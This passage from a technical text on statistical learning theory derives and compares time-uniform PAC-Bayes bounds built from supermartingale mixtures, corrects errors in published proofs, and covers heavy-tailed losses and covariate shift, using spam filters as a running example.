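By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. Therefore

E[exp(E_ρ[y_t(h)]) | F_{t−1}] ≤ E[E_ρ[exp(y_t(h))] | F_{t−1}] = E_ρ[E[exp(y_t(h)) | F_{t−1}]] ≤ 1.

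The equality swaps the order of two averages of a nonnegative quantity, which Tonelli's theorem allows when ρ does not depend on the data. The last step applies the one-step test to each hypothesis. The averaged process, which starts at 1, therefore passes the test too and is a supermartingale by a lemma that *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) lists as obvious.

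The proof needs three conditions:

- Each X_t(h) must be a supermartingale with respect to the same record of the past F_t.
- y_t(h) must be jointly measurable in the data and h, so that the averages over ρ make sense and the exchange is legitimate.
- E_ρ[|ξ_t(h)|] must be finite with probability 1, so that E_ρ[M_t] exists.

The last two conditions hold for any finite list of hypotheses, and the third holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The average variance may be infinite, in which case X_t(ρ) drops to zero and stays there. Chugg and colleagues impose a similar measurability condition on the mixture E_ρ[X_t(h)].

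The processes for different hypotheses may depend on one another in any way, as they do when the learner judges several filters on the same messages, but each must remain a supermartingale given the past of all of them. Suppose two ±1 walks use the same coin tosses, but the second walk is one toss behind. Each is a martingale relative to its own past, but anyone who sees both knows the second walk's next step. If that step is +1, the averaged process with λ = 1/2 and V_t = t has an expected one-step factor of 1.17. This problem does not arise for the learner's filters, because F_t contains all the examples so far and a fixed filter's loss on the next one has mean R(h) given those examples.

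### Geometric and arithmetic means

X_t(ρ) is the geometric mean of the processes X_t(h), with weights ρ. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, proves that a geometric mean of finitely many nonnegative martingales, with fixed weights and a starting value of 1, is a supermartingale. The proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (Jensen's inequality for a finite list) and also works for supermartingales. This establishes the property doubted in the earlier paper, for finite lists and fixed weights.

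The arithmetic mean E_ρ[X_t(h)] is also a supermartingale, and it is never smaller than the geometric mean. Let ρ_t be the distribution obtained by multiplying the weights ρ by X_t(h) and rescaling them. Then

ln E_ρ[X_t(h)] = ln X_t(ρ) + KL(ρ‖ρ_t),

which is the identity from the previous section with hypotheses in place of scales. The two means are far apart when the hypotheses have fared very differently.

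In an extreme case, one filter marks every message as spam, another marks none, and the labels are fair coin flips. One filter is right exactly when the other is wrong, so their deviation processes are M_t and −M_t. With equal weights, the averaged deviation is always zero, and for V_t = t/4 the geometric mean is exp(−λ²t/8). The arithmetic mean is cosh(λM_t) · exp(−λ²t/8), which grows large whenever either filter has been lucky. The geometric mean never exceeds 1, so a bound built on it never fails, even though Ville's inequality allows it to fail with probability up to δ.

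Balsubramani shows that the probability that the geometric mean of martingales ever reaches a level x is below 1/x for three reasons. The geometric mean loses some of its expected value at each step on which the martingales disagree, it may keep some value on paths that never reach x, and it may jump past x. Balsubramani also measured these losses for ensembles of trained image classifiers, drawn from one pool of twelve copies of the same architecture with different training recipes and another of twelve different architectures. Every ensemble of two or more models lost some expected value before crossing. At matched accuracy, ensembles of four and eight models lost more when the architectures differed.

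### Where Balsubramani's remark holds

The paper that contains the remark uses the conditional variance, with e − 2 in place of the factor 1/2. Each hypothesis has the exponential supermartingale for bounded increments described earlier. By Jensen's inequality, the average under any ρ fixed before the data has the same property, so the remark is wrong unless ρ depends on the data.

The two constant filters show how the supermartingale property fails in that case. After the first message, the learner moves all its weight to the filter that was right. Whatever the label was, that filter's deviation is +1/2 and its conditional variance is 1/4. Balsubramani's process at λ = 1/e² therefore always equals 1.07 after one message, but a supermartingale that starts at 1 has mean at most 1. With the factor 1/2 and λ = 2, the value is 1.65.

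Balsubramani correctly adds that the property, even if true, would control the process only for a fixed ρ, which is reason enough to look for a different argument when the learner will choose ρ later. The lemma after this remark bounds the mean of the averaged process at any stopping time by exp(KL(ρ‖π)), for any prior π fixed in advance. If ρ is also fixed in advance, taking π = ρ makes this bound 1, so the lemma already shows that the averaged process is an e-process, which is enough for Ville's inequality.

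### The averaged martingale's own variance

E_ρ[V_t] is the average of the hypotheses' separate variances. Since E_ρ[M_t] is itself a martingale, the learner might prefer to subtract that martingale's own variance. For the realised variance, the two choices differ at each example by

E_ρ[ξ_t(h)²] − (E_ρ[ξ_t(h)])²,

which is the variance of the increments across hypotheses. The averaged martingale's own variance is smaller whenever the increments differ between hypotheses, so it promises a tighter bound. Jensen's inequality does not justify this substitution, and it can fail even when ρ is fixed.

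Let two hypotheses have equal weight, and let their increments be (−1, 0), (0, −1) or (1, 1), each with probability 1/3. Each hypothesis on its own moves by −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. These increments are symmetric, so each hypothesis has an exponential supermartingale with its realised variance for every λ. The averaged increment is −1/2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which is not symmetric. At λ = −2 the expected one-step factors are

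- with the averaged martingale's own realised variance: (2e^(1 − 0.5) + e^(−2 − 2))/3 = 1.105,
- with the average of the two realised variances: (2e^(1 − 1) + e^(−2 − 2))/3 = 0.673.

With its own realised variance, the process reaches e³ = 20.1 if the first six averaged increments are all −1/2. This happens with probability 8.8%, whereas Ville's inequality would cap the probability of ever reaching 20 at 5%. Reversing the sign of every increment produces the same failure at λ = 2, where it affects the upper bound on the risk.

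The conditional variance of the average loss can fail in the same way, even for 0/1 loss. Suppose that on three quarters of the messages exactly two of three filters are wrong, with each pair equally likely, and that all three are right on the rest. Each filter has risk 1/2, so its exponential process with the conditional variance and λ²/2 is a supermartingale. The average loss is 2/3 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1/12. At λ = 3 the expected factor is 1.08 with this variance and 0.51 with the average of the filters' variances, which is 1/4.

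The learner can use the smaller variance if averaging preserves the condition that gave each hypothesis its supermartingale. Averaging preserves an upper bound of 1 on the increments, but it may not preserve symmetry if the increments depend on one another.

| Condition on every hypothesis | Variance process and ψ(λ) | Does the averaged martingale pass with its own variance? |
|---|---|---|
| increments in an interval of length 1 | t/4, λ²/2 | yes |
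| finite variance | combined variance, λ²/2 | yes |
| increments at most 1, λ > 0 | conditional variance, e^λ − λ − 1 | yes |
| increments at least −1, 0 ≤ λ < 1 | realised variance, −ln(1 − λ) − λ | yes |
| nonnegative losses, λ > 0 | uncentred second moment, λ²/2 | yes |
| symmetric increments | realised variance, λ²/2 | not always |
| 0/1 loss with risk at most 1/2, λ > 0 | conditional variance, λ²/2 | not always |

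Balsubramani's setting belongs to the third row, so even the averaged martingale's own conditional variance can be used there for fixed ρ. Using that variance for the three filters gives a total of 83 over 1,000 messages instead of 250, which lowers Freedman's 5% level for the averaged deviation from 39.7 to 23.3.

### What a fixed ρ gives the learner

By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

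E_ρ[M_t] ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + λE_ρ[V_t]/2 for all t at once.

For losses between 0 and 1 this becomes

E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ E_ρ[r_t(h)] + ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8.

The bound has no KL term and does not depend on the number of hypotheses. For the uniform distribution over 1,000 filters, a line tuned to 1,000 messages gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points at that sample size, the same as for a single filter. To cover whichever filter turns out best, the margin would have to be 7.0 points. The learner can also mix over λ just as it would for one hypothesis. When ρ is the reference distribution chosen in advance, a bound by Seldin and colleagues for bounded increments reduces to a two-sided version of this one at a single sample size.

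The guarantee covers the learner that draws a new filter for each message. If the average risk is at most 13.9%, up to half of the weight can lie on filters with risks of 27.8% or more. The average can also be about 50% when 999 filters guess and one has a risk of 1%, and the bound then does not show that the good filter exists.

The learner may use some data to choose ρ if it tests ρ on other data. It can choose ρ from the first 1,000 messages and restart the process at message 1,001, but the bound then leaves out the first 1,000. It can also choose a new ρ_t before each example. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses weights of this kind to combine two sequences of nonnegative factors, each with mean at most 1, and the product of the combined factors is a supermartingale. For a learner, such a process bounds the sum of E_{ρ_i}[ξ_i(h)],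 where each ρ_i is applied only to example i, and not E_{ρ_t}[M_t], where the latest distribution is applied to all the examples.

When the prior changes partway through, the processes have to be restarted. Chugg and colleagues observe correctly that a mixture whose weights depend only on earlier examples is a supermartingale from then on. However, their theorem on changing the prior keeps the value that each process has built up on those earlier examples, so the mixture's mean at the time of the change can exceed 1. For example, the memorising filter's deviation process M_t stands at 500 after 1,000 coin-flip labels. If the learner then moves its prior and posterior entirely to that filter, the exponent λM_t − λ²t/8 is about 74 at λ = 0.155, whereas the theorem would bound it by ln(6/δ) = 4.8 with probability 95%. The argument works if the processes count only the examples from message 1,001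 onwards.

The fixed-ρ result gives no guarantee for a ρ fitted to the same data that the bound uses. For each ρ chosen in advance, it holds with probability 1 − δ, but the cases in which it fails may differ from one ρ to the next. Whatever the labels are, one of the 2^1000 memorising filters matches them all, and a learner that fits ρ to the data will put its weight on that filter.

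## Bounds for every data-dependent distribution at once

If a learner puts all its weight on whichever of K independent walks with fair ±1 steps is ahead, the average under ρ is the leader's value, max_h M_t(h). With V_t = t, the averaged exponential process is then exp(λ max_h M_t(h) − λ²t/2). After one step with λ = 1, it equals e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 if at least one walk went up and e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22 if all of them went down. Its mean is 1.29 for two walks and 1.65 for ten, but the mean of a supermartingale that starts at 1 cannot exceed 1. For a single walk chosen in advance, the mean is 0.94.

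A bound that ignores the fact that the leader was picked from many walks fails almost every time. The 5% line tuned to t = 1,000 is at 77.4 at that time. A single walk is above it then with probability 0.7%, but the leader of 1,000 walks is above it with probability over 99.9% and is typically near 102.

The guarantee for a distribution ρ fixed in advance has the form "for every ρ, with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds for that ρ". A learner that fits ρ to the data needs a stronger guarantee, that with probability 1 − δ the bound holds for every ρ simultaneously. PAC-Bayes bounds provide this. The learner fixes a distribution π over hypotheses, called the prior, before seeing the data, and may then choose any distribution ρ, called the posterior. The bound increases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, KL(ρ‖π).

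### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Let f be a function that gives each hypothesis a score, with E_π[e^f] finite. The Donsker–Varadhan formula is

sup_ρ (E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π)) = ln E_π[e^f].

To prove it, multiply each prior weight π(h) by e^f(h) and divide by E_π[e^f], so that the new weights add up to 1. Call the result π_f. For any ρ with finite KL(ρ‖π),

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ln(ρ/π_f)] + E_ρ[ln(π_f/π)] = KL(ρ‖π_f) + E_ρ[f] − ln E_π[e^f].

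Rearranging gives

E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π) = ln E_π[e^f] − KL(ρ‖π_f).

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most ln E_π[e^f], with equality at ρ = π_f. If E_ρ[f] is infinite at ρ = π_f, capping f gives distributions for which the left side is arbitrarily close to the supremum. If KL(ρ‖π) is infinite, the penalty excludes ρ.

Suppose two walks have equal prior weights and λ = 1, and one steps up while the other steps down. Their scores are 0.5 and −1.5. The ρ that maximizes the average score minus the divergence puts 88% of its weight on the walk that stepped up. Its average score is 0.262 and its divergence is 0.328, so the difference is −0.066, or ln 0.94. Putting all the weight on that walk raises the average score to 0.5 and the divergence to ln 2 = 0.693, so the difference falls to −0.193.

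If the prior π is uniform over K hypotheses, a posterior concentrated on one hypothesis has KL divergence ln K from π, and a posterior spread evenly over m of them has divergence ln(K/m). If π is continuous, as it is for a filter with real-valued parameters, the divergence of a posterior on a single point is infinite, so the learner has to spread its posterior over a region to get a finite bound.

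### One average in place of a supremum

At any time t, use the exponent f(h) = λM_t(h) − λ²V_t(h)/2 as the score. Exponentiating the formula gives

sup_ρ exp(E_ρ[λM_t − λ²V_t/2] − KL(ρ‖π)) = E_π[X_t(h)].

The right-hand side does not contain ρ. It is an average of supermartingales under weights fixed in advance, so it is itself a supermartingale that starts at 1. By optional stopping, for every stopping time τ,

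E[sup_ρ exp(E_ρ[λM_τ − λ²V_τ/2] − KL(ρ‖π))] ≤ 1.

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the learner may choose ρ after seeing all the data up to τ. In the opening example the supremum has mean 0.94 for any number of walks. Ville's inequality turns the same average into a bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[M_t] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λE_ρ[V_t]/2 for all t and all ρ at once.

For losses between 0 and 1 and V_t = t/4, this gives

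E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ E_ρ[r_t(h)] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λt) + λ/8.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 filters, a uniform prior and δ = 5%, and picks one filter after 1,000 messages. The divergence of this choice from the prior is ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the confidence level adds ln 20 = 3.0. At the best scale for this total, λ = 0.28, the margin is 7.0 percentage points, the same as for a union bound over the filters. The PAC-Bayes bound improves on the union bound when many filters do about equally well. If the learner spreads ρ evenly over the 100 best, the divergence falls to ln 10 = 2.3 and the margin to 5.1 points, provided the learner chose λ = 0.21 beforehand.

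The posterior π_f minimises the bound and is often called the Gibbs posterior. When V_t is the same for all hypotheses, it weights each filter in proportion to π(h)exp(−λt·r_t(h)). At λ = 0.28, every additional error multiplies a filter's weight by about three quarters.

At t = 1,000, the KL term raises the bound for the leader of the 1,000 independent walks from 77 to 141, above the leader's typical value of 102.

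### The master theorem

Chugg and colleagues state the argument for a wide class of processes. Suppose that for each hypothesis h, exp(P_t(h)) never exceeds a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less, and that π does not depend on the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[P_t(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) for all t and all ρ at once.

The proof bounds the left side by KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(P_t(h))], replaces exp(P_t(h)) with the supermartingale that bounds it from above, and applies Ville's inequality to the average over π. As in the fixed-ρ case, each process must be a supermartingale given the past of all the processes.

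For a sub-ψ process, P_t(h) = λS_t(h) − ψ(λ)V_t(h). Averaging both sides of the single-hypothesis bound over ρ and replacing ln(1/δ) with KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) therefore gives a PAC-Bayes bound for every valid pair of a variance process V_t and a function ψ. With Hoeffding's V_t = t/4 and λ tuned to one sample size n, the bound equals a fixed-time PAC-Bayes bound by Catoni at n and also holds simultaneously at every other sample size.

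For losses between 0 and 1, the exact exponential moment of 0/1 loss gives a tighter result. Here P_t(h) = −λt·r_t(h) − t ln(1 − (1 − e^−λ)R(h)). Since −ln(1 − ax) is convex in x, averaging over ρ and solving for the average risk yields

E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ (1 − exp(−λE_ρ[r_t(h)] − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/t)) / (1 − e^−λ).

If the filter picked from the 1,000 has made 100 errors on 1,000 messages, this formula with λ = 0.45 gives an upper bound of 14.7% on its risk, compared with 17.0% for the Hoeffding version.

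### Why the prior may not see the data

The proof needs a data-free π at one point, where it exchanges two averages as in the fixed-ρ case:

E[E_π[X_t(h)] | F_{t−1}] = E_π[E[X_t(h) | F_{t−1}]].

Haddouche and Guedj prove this exchange as a separate lemma for data-free priors. If π depends on the next example, it may put large weights on hypotheses that happened to do well on that example, and the exchange fails. In the extreme case, the learner puts all of π's weight on the leading walk after the first step and sets ρ = π. Then KL(ρ‖π) is zero, and the supposed supermartingale has mean 1.65 for ten walks.

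The prior may depend on the unknown distribution of the examples, because that distribution is fixed before any example arrives. With such a prior, the learner cannot compute KL(ρ‖π) and needs a separate upper bound on it.

A learner can also build a prior from its first n examples. Given those examples, the prior is fixed, so the theorem applies to processes that start at example n + 1:

X_{n,t}(h) = exp(λ(M_t(h) − M_n(h)) − λ²(V_t(h) − V_n(h))/2).

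The empirical risk in the resulting bound counts only the examples after n, so the bound is tighter only if the early examples narrow the choice enough. Suppose the learner uses 200 of its 1,000 messages to shortlist ten of the 1,000 filters and then picks one of the ten on the remaining 800. The margin is 5.8 points, compared with 7.0 without a shortlist. A shortlist of 100 gives a margin of 6.9, which is almost no improvement.

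A filter outside the shortlist would have prior weight zero and an infinite divergence. To avoid this, the learner can give half of the prior to the shortlist and spread the other half over all 1,000 filters. The margin is then 6.1 points for the ten shortlisted filters and 8.1 for the others.

A learner who changes the prior repeatedly can give the i-th prior, counting from zero, a failure probability of δ/((i + 1)(i + 2)), as Chugg and colleagues do. This adds ln 6 ≈ 1.8 to the numerator after the first change and ln 132 ≈ 4.9 after the tenth, compared with a prior that has all of δ. Their theorem on changing priors omits the restart, which is necessary for the reason given in the previous section.

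Haddouche and Guedj avoid the restart by using a new prior π_i and a new posterior ρ_i for each example. The prior π_i may depend on the first i − 1 examples, and the bound counts the loss on example i only for ρ_i. The bound also adds up the divergences between each ρ_i and π_i. If each is only 0.01, they total 10 after 1,000 examples, which is more than the divergence from picking one of 1,000 filters once. The theorem bounds the sum of the risks of ρ_1, ρ_2, and so on, so it does not guarantee that the latest posterior has low risk.

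### A gap in a published proof

Balsubramani was the first to claim a PAC-Bayes bound that also holds at all times, in a paper on martingale mixtures posted in 2015. The theorem is correct, but its proof has the quantifiers in the wrong order at a crucial step.

Write U_t = 2(e − 2)V_t, where V_t is the conditional variance. The paper's key lemma covers every stopping time τ, every |λ| ≤ 1/e² and every ρ:

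E[exp(λE_ρ[M_τ] − λ²E_ρ[U_τ]/2)] ≤ exp(KL(ρ‖π)).

The expectation in the lemma averages over the data with ρ held fixed, so both sides are plain numbers and the word "simultaneously" in "simultaneously for all distributions" is redundant.

The paper first proves a law of large numbers, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, |E_ρ[M_t]| ≤ λ_0E_ρ[U_t] for every ρ and every t from a time τ_0(ρ) on, where λ_0 = 0.086. The proof lets τ be the first time some ρ violates this bound and then applies the lemma to "this ρ". But that ρ depends on the data, and the lemma does not cover a data-dependent choice of ρ. The proof of the main theorem repeats this step with a ρ found at another stopping time.

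An artificial example shows that the step is invalid in general. One of K = 1,000 hypotheses is drawn at random, and Y_h is K² for the drawn hypothesis and zero for the others. Under a uniform prior, a fixed ρ concentrated on one hypothesis has E[Y_h] = K = exp(KL(ρ‖π)). For any other ρ, exp(E_ρ[ln Y_h]) is zero. Every fixed ρ therefore satisfies the conclusion of the lemma. But if the learner chooses ρ after the draw and concentrates it on the drawn hypothesis, the ratio Y_h/exp(KL(ρ‖π)) is always 1,000, while the proof requires its mean to be at most 1.

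The repair is already in the paper, in an inequality from the lemma's own proof:

exp(λE_ρ[M_τ] − λ²E_ρ[U_τ]/2) ≤ exp(KL(ρ‖π)) · E_π[exp(λM_τ − λ²U_τ/2)].

This inequality holds for every outcome of the data, and the last factor is the same for all ρ. Dividing by exp(KL(ρ‖π)) and taking the supremum before the expectation gives the statement required for the proofs. The text dated October 2018 still has the original argument.

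With this inequality, the whole theorem follows from two averages. Let X_t(λ, h) = exp(λM_t(h) − λ²U_t(h)/2), and let f be the density over scales that gives the iterated-logarithm bound for a single walk. Define

- A_t = ½E_π[X_t(λ_0, h)] + ½E_π[X_t(−λ_0, h)],
- B_t = ∫ E_π[X_t(λ, h)] f(λ) dλ.

Both are supermartingales that start at 1. By Ville's inequality, both stay below 2/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the argument is deterministic, so ρ can depend on the data in any way.

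Take any ρ and t with E_ρ[U_t] ≥ (2/λ_0²)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4/δ)), the condition that defines τ_0(ρ). Then

½ exp(λ_0|E_ρ[M_t]| − λ_0²E_ρ[U_t]/2) ≤ exp(KL(ρ‖π)) · A_t < 2 exp(KL(ρ‖π))/δ.

Taking logarithms gives λ_0|E_ρ[M_t]| < λ_0²E_ρ[U_t]/2 + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4/δ) ≤ λ_0²E_ρ[U_t], which is the law of large numbers. It also means that the scales near |E_ρ[M_t]|/E_ρ[U_t] lie in the range of f. The lower bound on the single-walk mixture therefore applies to B_t, with E_ρ[M_t] and E_ρ[U_t] in place of M_t and t and an extra factor exp(−KL(ρ‖π)). Since B_t is below 2/δ, this yields the theorem:

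|E_ρ[M_t]| ≤ √( 6(e − 2)E_ρ[V_t] · (2 ln ln(3(e − 2)E_ρ[V_t]/|E_ρ[M_t]|) + ln(2/δ) + KL(ρ‖π)) )

for every ρ and every t ≥ τ_0(ρ) at once. The steps of each martingale may be as large as e². The paper's own calculation leads to 4.7(e − 2) inside the iterated logarithm, not the 3(e − 2) in the theorem, but computing the weight of the relevant scales exactly justifies the smaller number.

### Balsubramani's theorem and the bound by Seldin and colleagues

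The earlier PAC-Bayes bound for martingales, by Seldin and colleagues, holds at one sample size t. In Balsubramani's restatement, it says that if KL(ρ‖π) is small enough compared with E_ρ[V_t], then

|E_ρ[M_t]| ≤ √( (1 + e)²(e − 2)E_ρ[V_t] · (ln ln((e − 2)t/ln(2/δ)) + ln(2/δ) + KL(ρ‖π)) ).

The best λ depends on ρ, which the learner does not know in advance. Seldin and colleagues handle this with a grid of λ values and a union bound, while Balsubramani averages over λ. Averaging also handles the unknown stopping time.

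Balsubramani's leading constant is 4.3, against 9.9 for Seldin and colleagues, which makes the bound about a third narrower. Its iterated logarithm also contains the variance instead of t. This makes little difference in practice, although Balsubramani calls it "very significant" when the variance is much smaller than t. For a total variance of 100 after a million examples, with 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 5%, the iterated-logarithm term is 2.2 in Balsubramani's bound and 2.5 in Seldin and colleagues'. The main advantages of Balsubramani's bound are its smaller constant and its validity at all times.

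For one filter picked from 1,000 at δ = 5%, applying the theorem directly to 0/1 loss gives a bound only after τ_0(ρ), when the total variance reaches 2,135. That takes at least 8,500 messages. The theorem allows steps of size up to e², and steps under 0/1 loss are at most 1, so M_t can be multiplied by e² before the theorem is applied. This lowers the required variance to 39, or 157 messages for filters with risk near 1/2. The only other change is a factor of e² inside the iterated logarithm.

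### Averaging over scales and hypotheses together

Normal weights on λ give a simpler bound that is also tighter at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose X_t(λ, h) = exp(λM_t(h) − λ²V_t(h)/2) is a supermartingale for every real λ, as it is with V_t = t/4 for losses between 0 and 1. For each λ, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

exp(λE_ρ[M_t] − λ²E_ρ[V_t]/2) ≤ exp(KL(ρ‖π)) · E_π[X_t(λ, h)].

Average both sides over λ with a normal density of mean zero and variance β. The integral on the left is the one for a single hypothesis, with E_ρ[M_t] and E_ρ[V_t] in place of M_t and V_t. Writing s = 1 + βE_ρ[V_t], we get

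s^(−1/2) · exp(β(E_ρ[M_t])²/(2s)) ≤ exp(KL(ρ‖π)) · W_t,

where W_t is the average of X_t(λ, h) over both λ and h. W_t is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for E_ρ[M_t] gives

|E_ρ[M_t]| < √( (2s/β) · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√s/δ)) ) for all t and all ρ at once.

For the filter chosen from 1,000 candidates after 1,000 messages, V_t = 250. With β = 0.1, s = 26 and the bound is 77.4. This gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the fixed-time bound.

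Chugg and colleagues state a smaller bound, √((s/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(s/δ))), in both the preprint and the journal version. In both appendices, they compute the normal integral correctly up to the last line, where they drop a factor of 1/2 from the exponent.

The printed bound is false. For a single hypothesis the divergence is zero, and the formula equals the correct one with √δ in place of δ, so at a nominal 5% it allows a failure probability of 22.4%. Brownian motion with V_t = t crosses the bound on one side or the other with exactly that probability, and by symmetry it crosses the upper side with probability at least 11.2%. Choosing among hypotheses makes the error larger, because the formula includes only half the necessary divergence. For 1,000 independent ±1 random walks at t = 1,000 with β = 0.025, the printed bound is 117 and the correct one is 155. The highest walk is above 117 at that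 single time with probability about 10%.

The missing factor also accounts for the claim that the bound improves by √2 on one that McAllester proved in 1999 for a single sample size n. With β = 4(n − 1)/n, so that s = n, the correct margin is

√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The time-uniform bound has ln(√n/δ) where McAllester's has ln(n/δ). For the filter picked from 1,000, the margin falls from 9.2 points to 8.2, and the time-uniform bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

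*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) gives a simple technique for making any existing PAC-Bayes bound valid at all times. The crudest way to do this is the union bound over sample sizes described earlier. The table compares that union bound's margin, in percentage points, with those of the other bounds for one filter picked from 1,000, with δ = 5% and a variance of 1/4 per message.

| Bound | Valid at all t? | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 | t = 100,000 |
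|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding with KL, λ tuned to each t | no | 22.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| Seldin and colleagues | no | | 17.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Single line, λ = 0.28 | yes | 38.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Union bound over sample sizes | yes | 30.9 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Balsubramani, rescaled | yes | | 11.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Normal mixture, β = 0.1 | yes | 27.1 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 0.83 |

The mixture bound, Seldin and colleagues' bound and Balsubramani's bound limit deviations in both directions, and the others in only one. Seldin and colleagues' bound and Balsubramani's also shrink as the variance falls, which the table does not show. If the filters' risks are near 10%, the variance per message is 0.09 and Balsubramani's margin at 10,000 messages falls from 3.8 points to 2.3, below the mixture's 2.5. Because the learner does not know this variance, it has to solve the inequality for the risk.

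### Heavy-tailed losses

Nothing in the master theorem requires bounded losses. Haddouche and Guedj use the sum of the realised and conditional variances as the variance process. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ at once,

|E_ρ[M_t]| ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/λ + (λ/2) · E_ρ[realised variance + conditional variance].

The bound by Seldin and colleagues required bounded steps and an upper limit on λ. An earlier bound for unbounded losses, by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, required independent data and held for a single posterior, whereas a learner comparing several posteriors needs a bound that holds for all of them at once.

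The weights 1/3 and 2/3 on the two variances would halve the last term on average. For nonnegative losses, the uncentred second moment gives an upper bound on the risk:

E_ρ[R(h)] ≤ E_ρ[r_t(h)] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λt) + (λ/2) · E_ρ[E[ℓ(h, Z)²]].

Suppose the mean squared loss is 1, both in expectation and on the sample. For one hypothesis picked from 1,000 after 1,000 examples, Haddouche and Guedj's risk bound has a margin of 0.21 at its best λ, and the bound above has a margin of 0.14.

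With λ fixed, the last term does not shrink as data accumulate. Haddouche and Guedj point out that setting λ = 1/√m gives the usual rate at the sample size m but not at all sizes together, and they recommend a fixed λ. Averaging over positive scales with half-normal weights removes the floor. If B is an upper limit on E_ρ[E[ℓ(h, Z)²]], then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[M_t] ≤ √( 2(tB + 1/β) · ln(1 + √(1 + βtB) · exp(KL(ρ‖π))/(2δ)) ) for all t and all such ρ.

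For B = 1 and β = 0.02, the margin in the same example is 0.15 at 1,000 examples and 0.016 at 100,000. With the single line at λ = 0.14, the margin at 100,000 examples would still be 0.071.

The learner has to know B, and what this requires depends on the loss. For the squared loss (h − z)², the bound contains (h − z)⁴, so it needs fourth moments. Haddouche and Guedj mistakenly say that it is enough for the data to have finite variance and the posteriors to have bounded means and variances. Their condition is right for the absolute loss |h − z|. If the data have mean μ and variance σ² and the posterior has mean a and variance b, the expected square of the absolute loss is σ² + b + (a − μ)².

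A bound that depends on the realised variance can become much wider when the learner cannot compute that variance. Haddouche and Guedj study a bandit problem, in which a player chooses one of K actions in each round and sees only that action's reward. They bound the unknown realised variance with Markov's inequality, which puts 1/δ where exponential bounds have ln(1/δ). Their bound has the factor 1 + 2K/δ under the root, where the result of Seldin and colleagues has e − 2. For ten actions at δ = 5%, this makes their bound about 24 times as wide. The bound also holds only at one sample size, and Haddouche and Guedj leave a sharper treatment open.

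### When the examples come from another distribution

Sometimes a learner has examples from one distribution Q but wants the risk under another distribution P. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For instance, an email service may have labelled messages from business customers and want a filter for students. The learner can correct for the shift by weighting each example's loss by the density ratio r* = dP/dQ, which measures how much more common the example is under P than under Q. The weighted average loss then has mean E_Q[r*(Z)ℓ(h, Z)], which equals the risk under P.

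The ratio is usually unknown. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network r_θ to approximate it and split the error in two:

R_P(h) − weighted empirical risk = E_Q[(r* − r_θ)(Z)ℓ(h, Z)] + (E_Q[r_θ(Z)ℓ(h, Z)] − weighted empirical risk).

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the second part, provided that r_θ comes from other data than the sample in the bound. At one sample size, its margin for weighted losses between 0 and 1 is

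√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln t + 2) / (2t − 1) ).

For one filter picked from 1,000 after 1,000 messages, this is 9.7 points. The time-uniform version splits time into epochs of geometrically growing length and holds at every sample size from some minimum onward. It is larger by a factor of order √(ln ln t).

The condition that weighted losses lie between 0 and 1 strongly restricts the weights. Enabe and Provasi train the network so that the weights average 1 under Q. With 0/1 loss, no weight may exceed 1 on a message that some filter gets wrong. If every message is misclassified by at least one filter, all the weights must equal 1 to keep that average, which means there is no shift. If the largest weight is b, the learner has to divide the loss by b, and the margin grows by the same factor. At b = 5, the margin is 48 points.

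A supermartingale for nonnegative losses avoids this because it depends on the mean square of the weights, not their maximum. For 0/1 loss, E_Q[(r_θ(Z)ℓ(h, Z))²] is at most E_Q[r_θ(Z)²]. If this mean square is 2 and λ is tuned for 1,000 messages, the margin at that size is 20 points, and the bound also holds at every other size. Enabe and Provasi already penalise large values of E_Q[r_θ(Z)²] when they train the network.

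Neither version reduces the error from the ratio. For 0/1 loss, this error is at most E_Q[|r* − r_θ|], which does not shrink as the sample in the bound grows and which the learner cannot compute without knowing r*. In Enabe and Provasi's experiments on real tabular data, the fixed-time bound fell short of its nominal coverage in one case. Coverage varied across the data splits with the size of the shift in the labels, a shift that a ratio based on the inputs alone cannot correct.

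## Moment bounds that hold at each sample size but form no supermartingale

The PAC-Bayes bounds in the last section contain a scale λ, which the learner has to fix in advance or average over. John Langford and Matthias Seeger began another family in 2001, for losses between 0 and 1, that has no λ and is among the tightest at a single sample size. These bounds measure the gap between the empirical risk and the risk by

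kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves the standard form. For a sample size t ≥ 8 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

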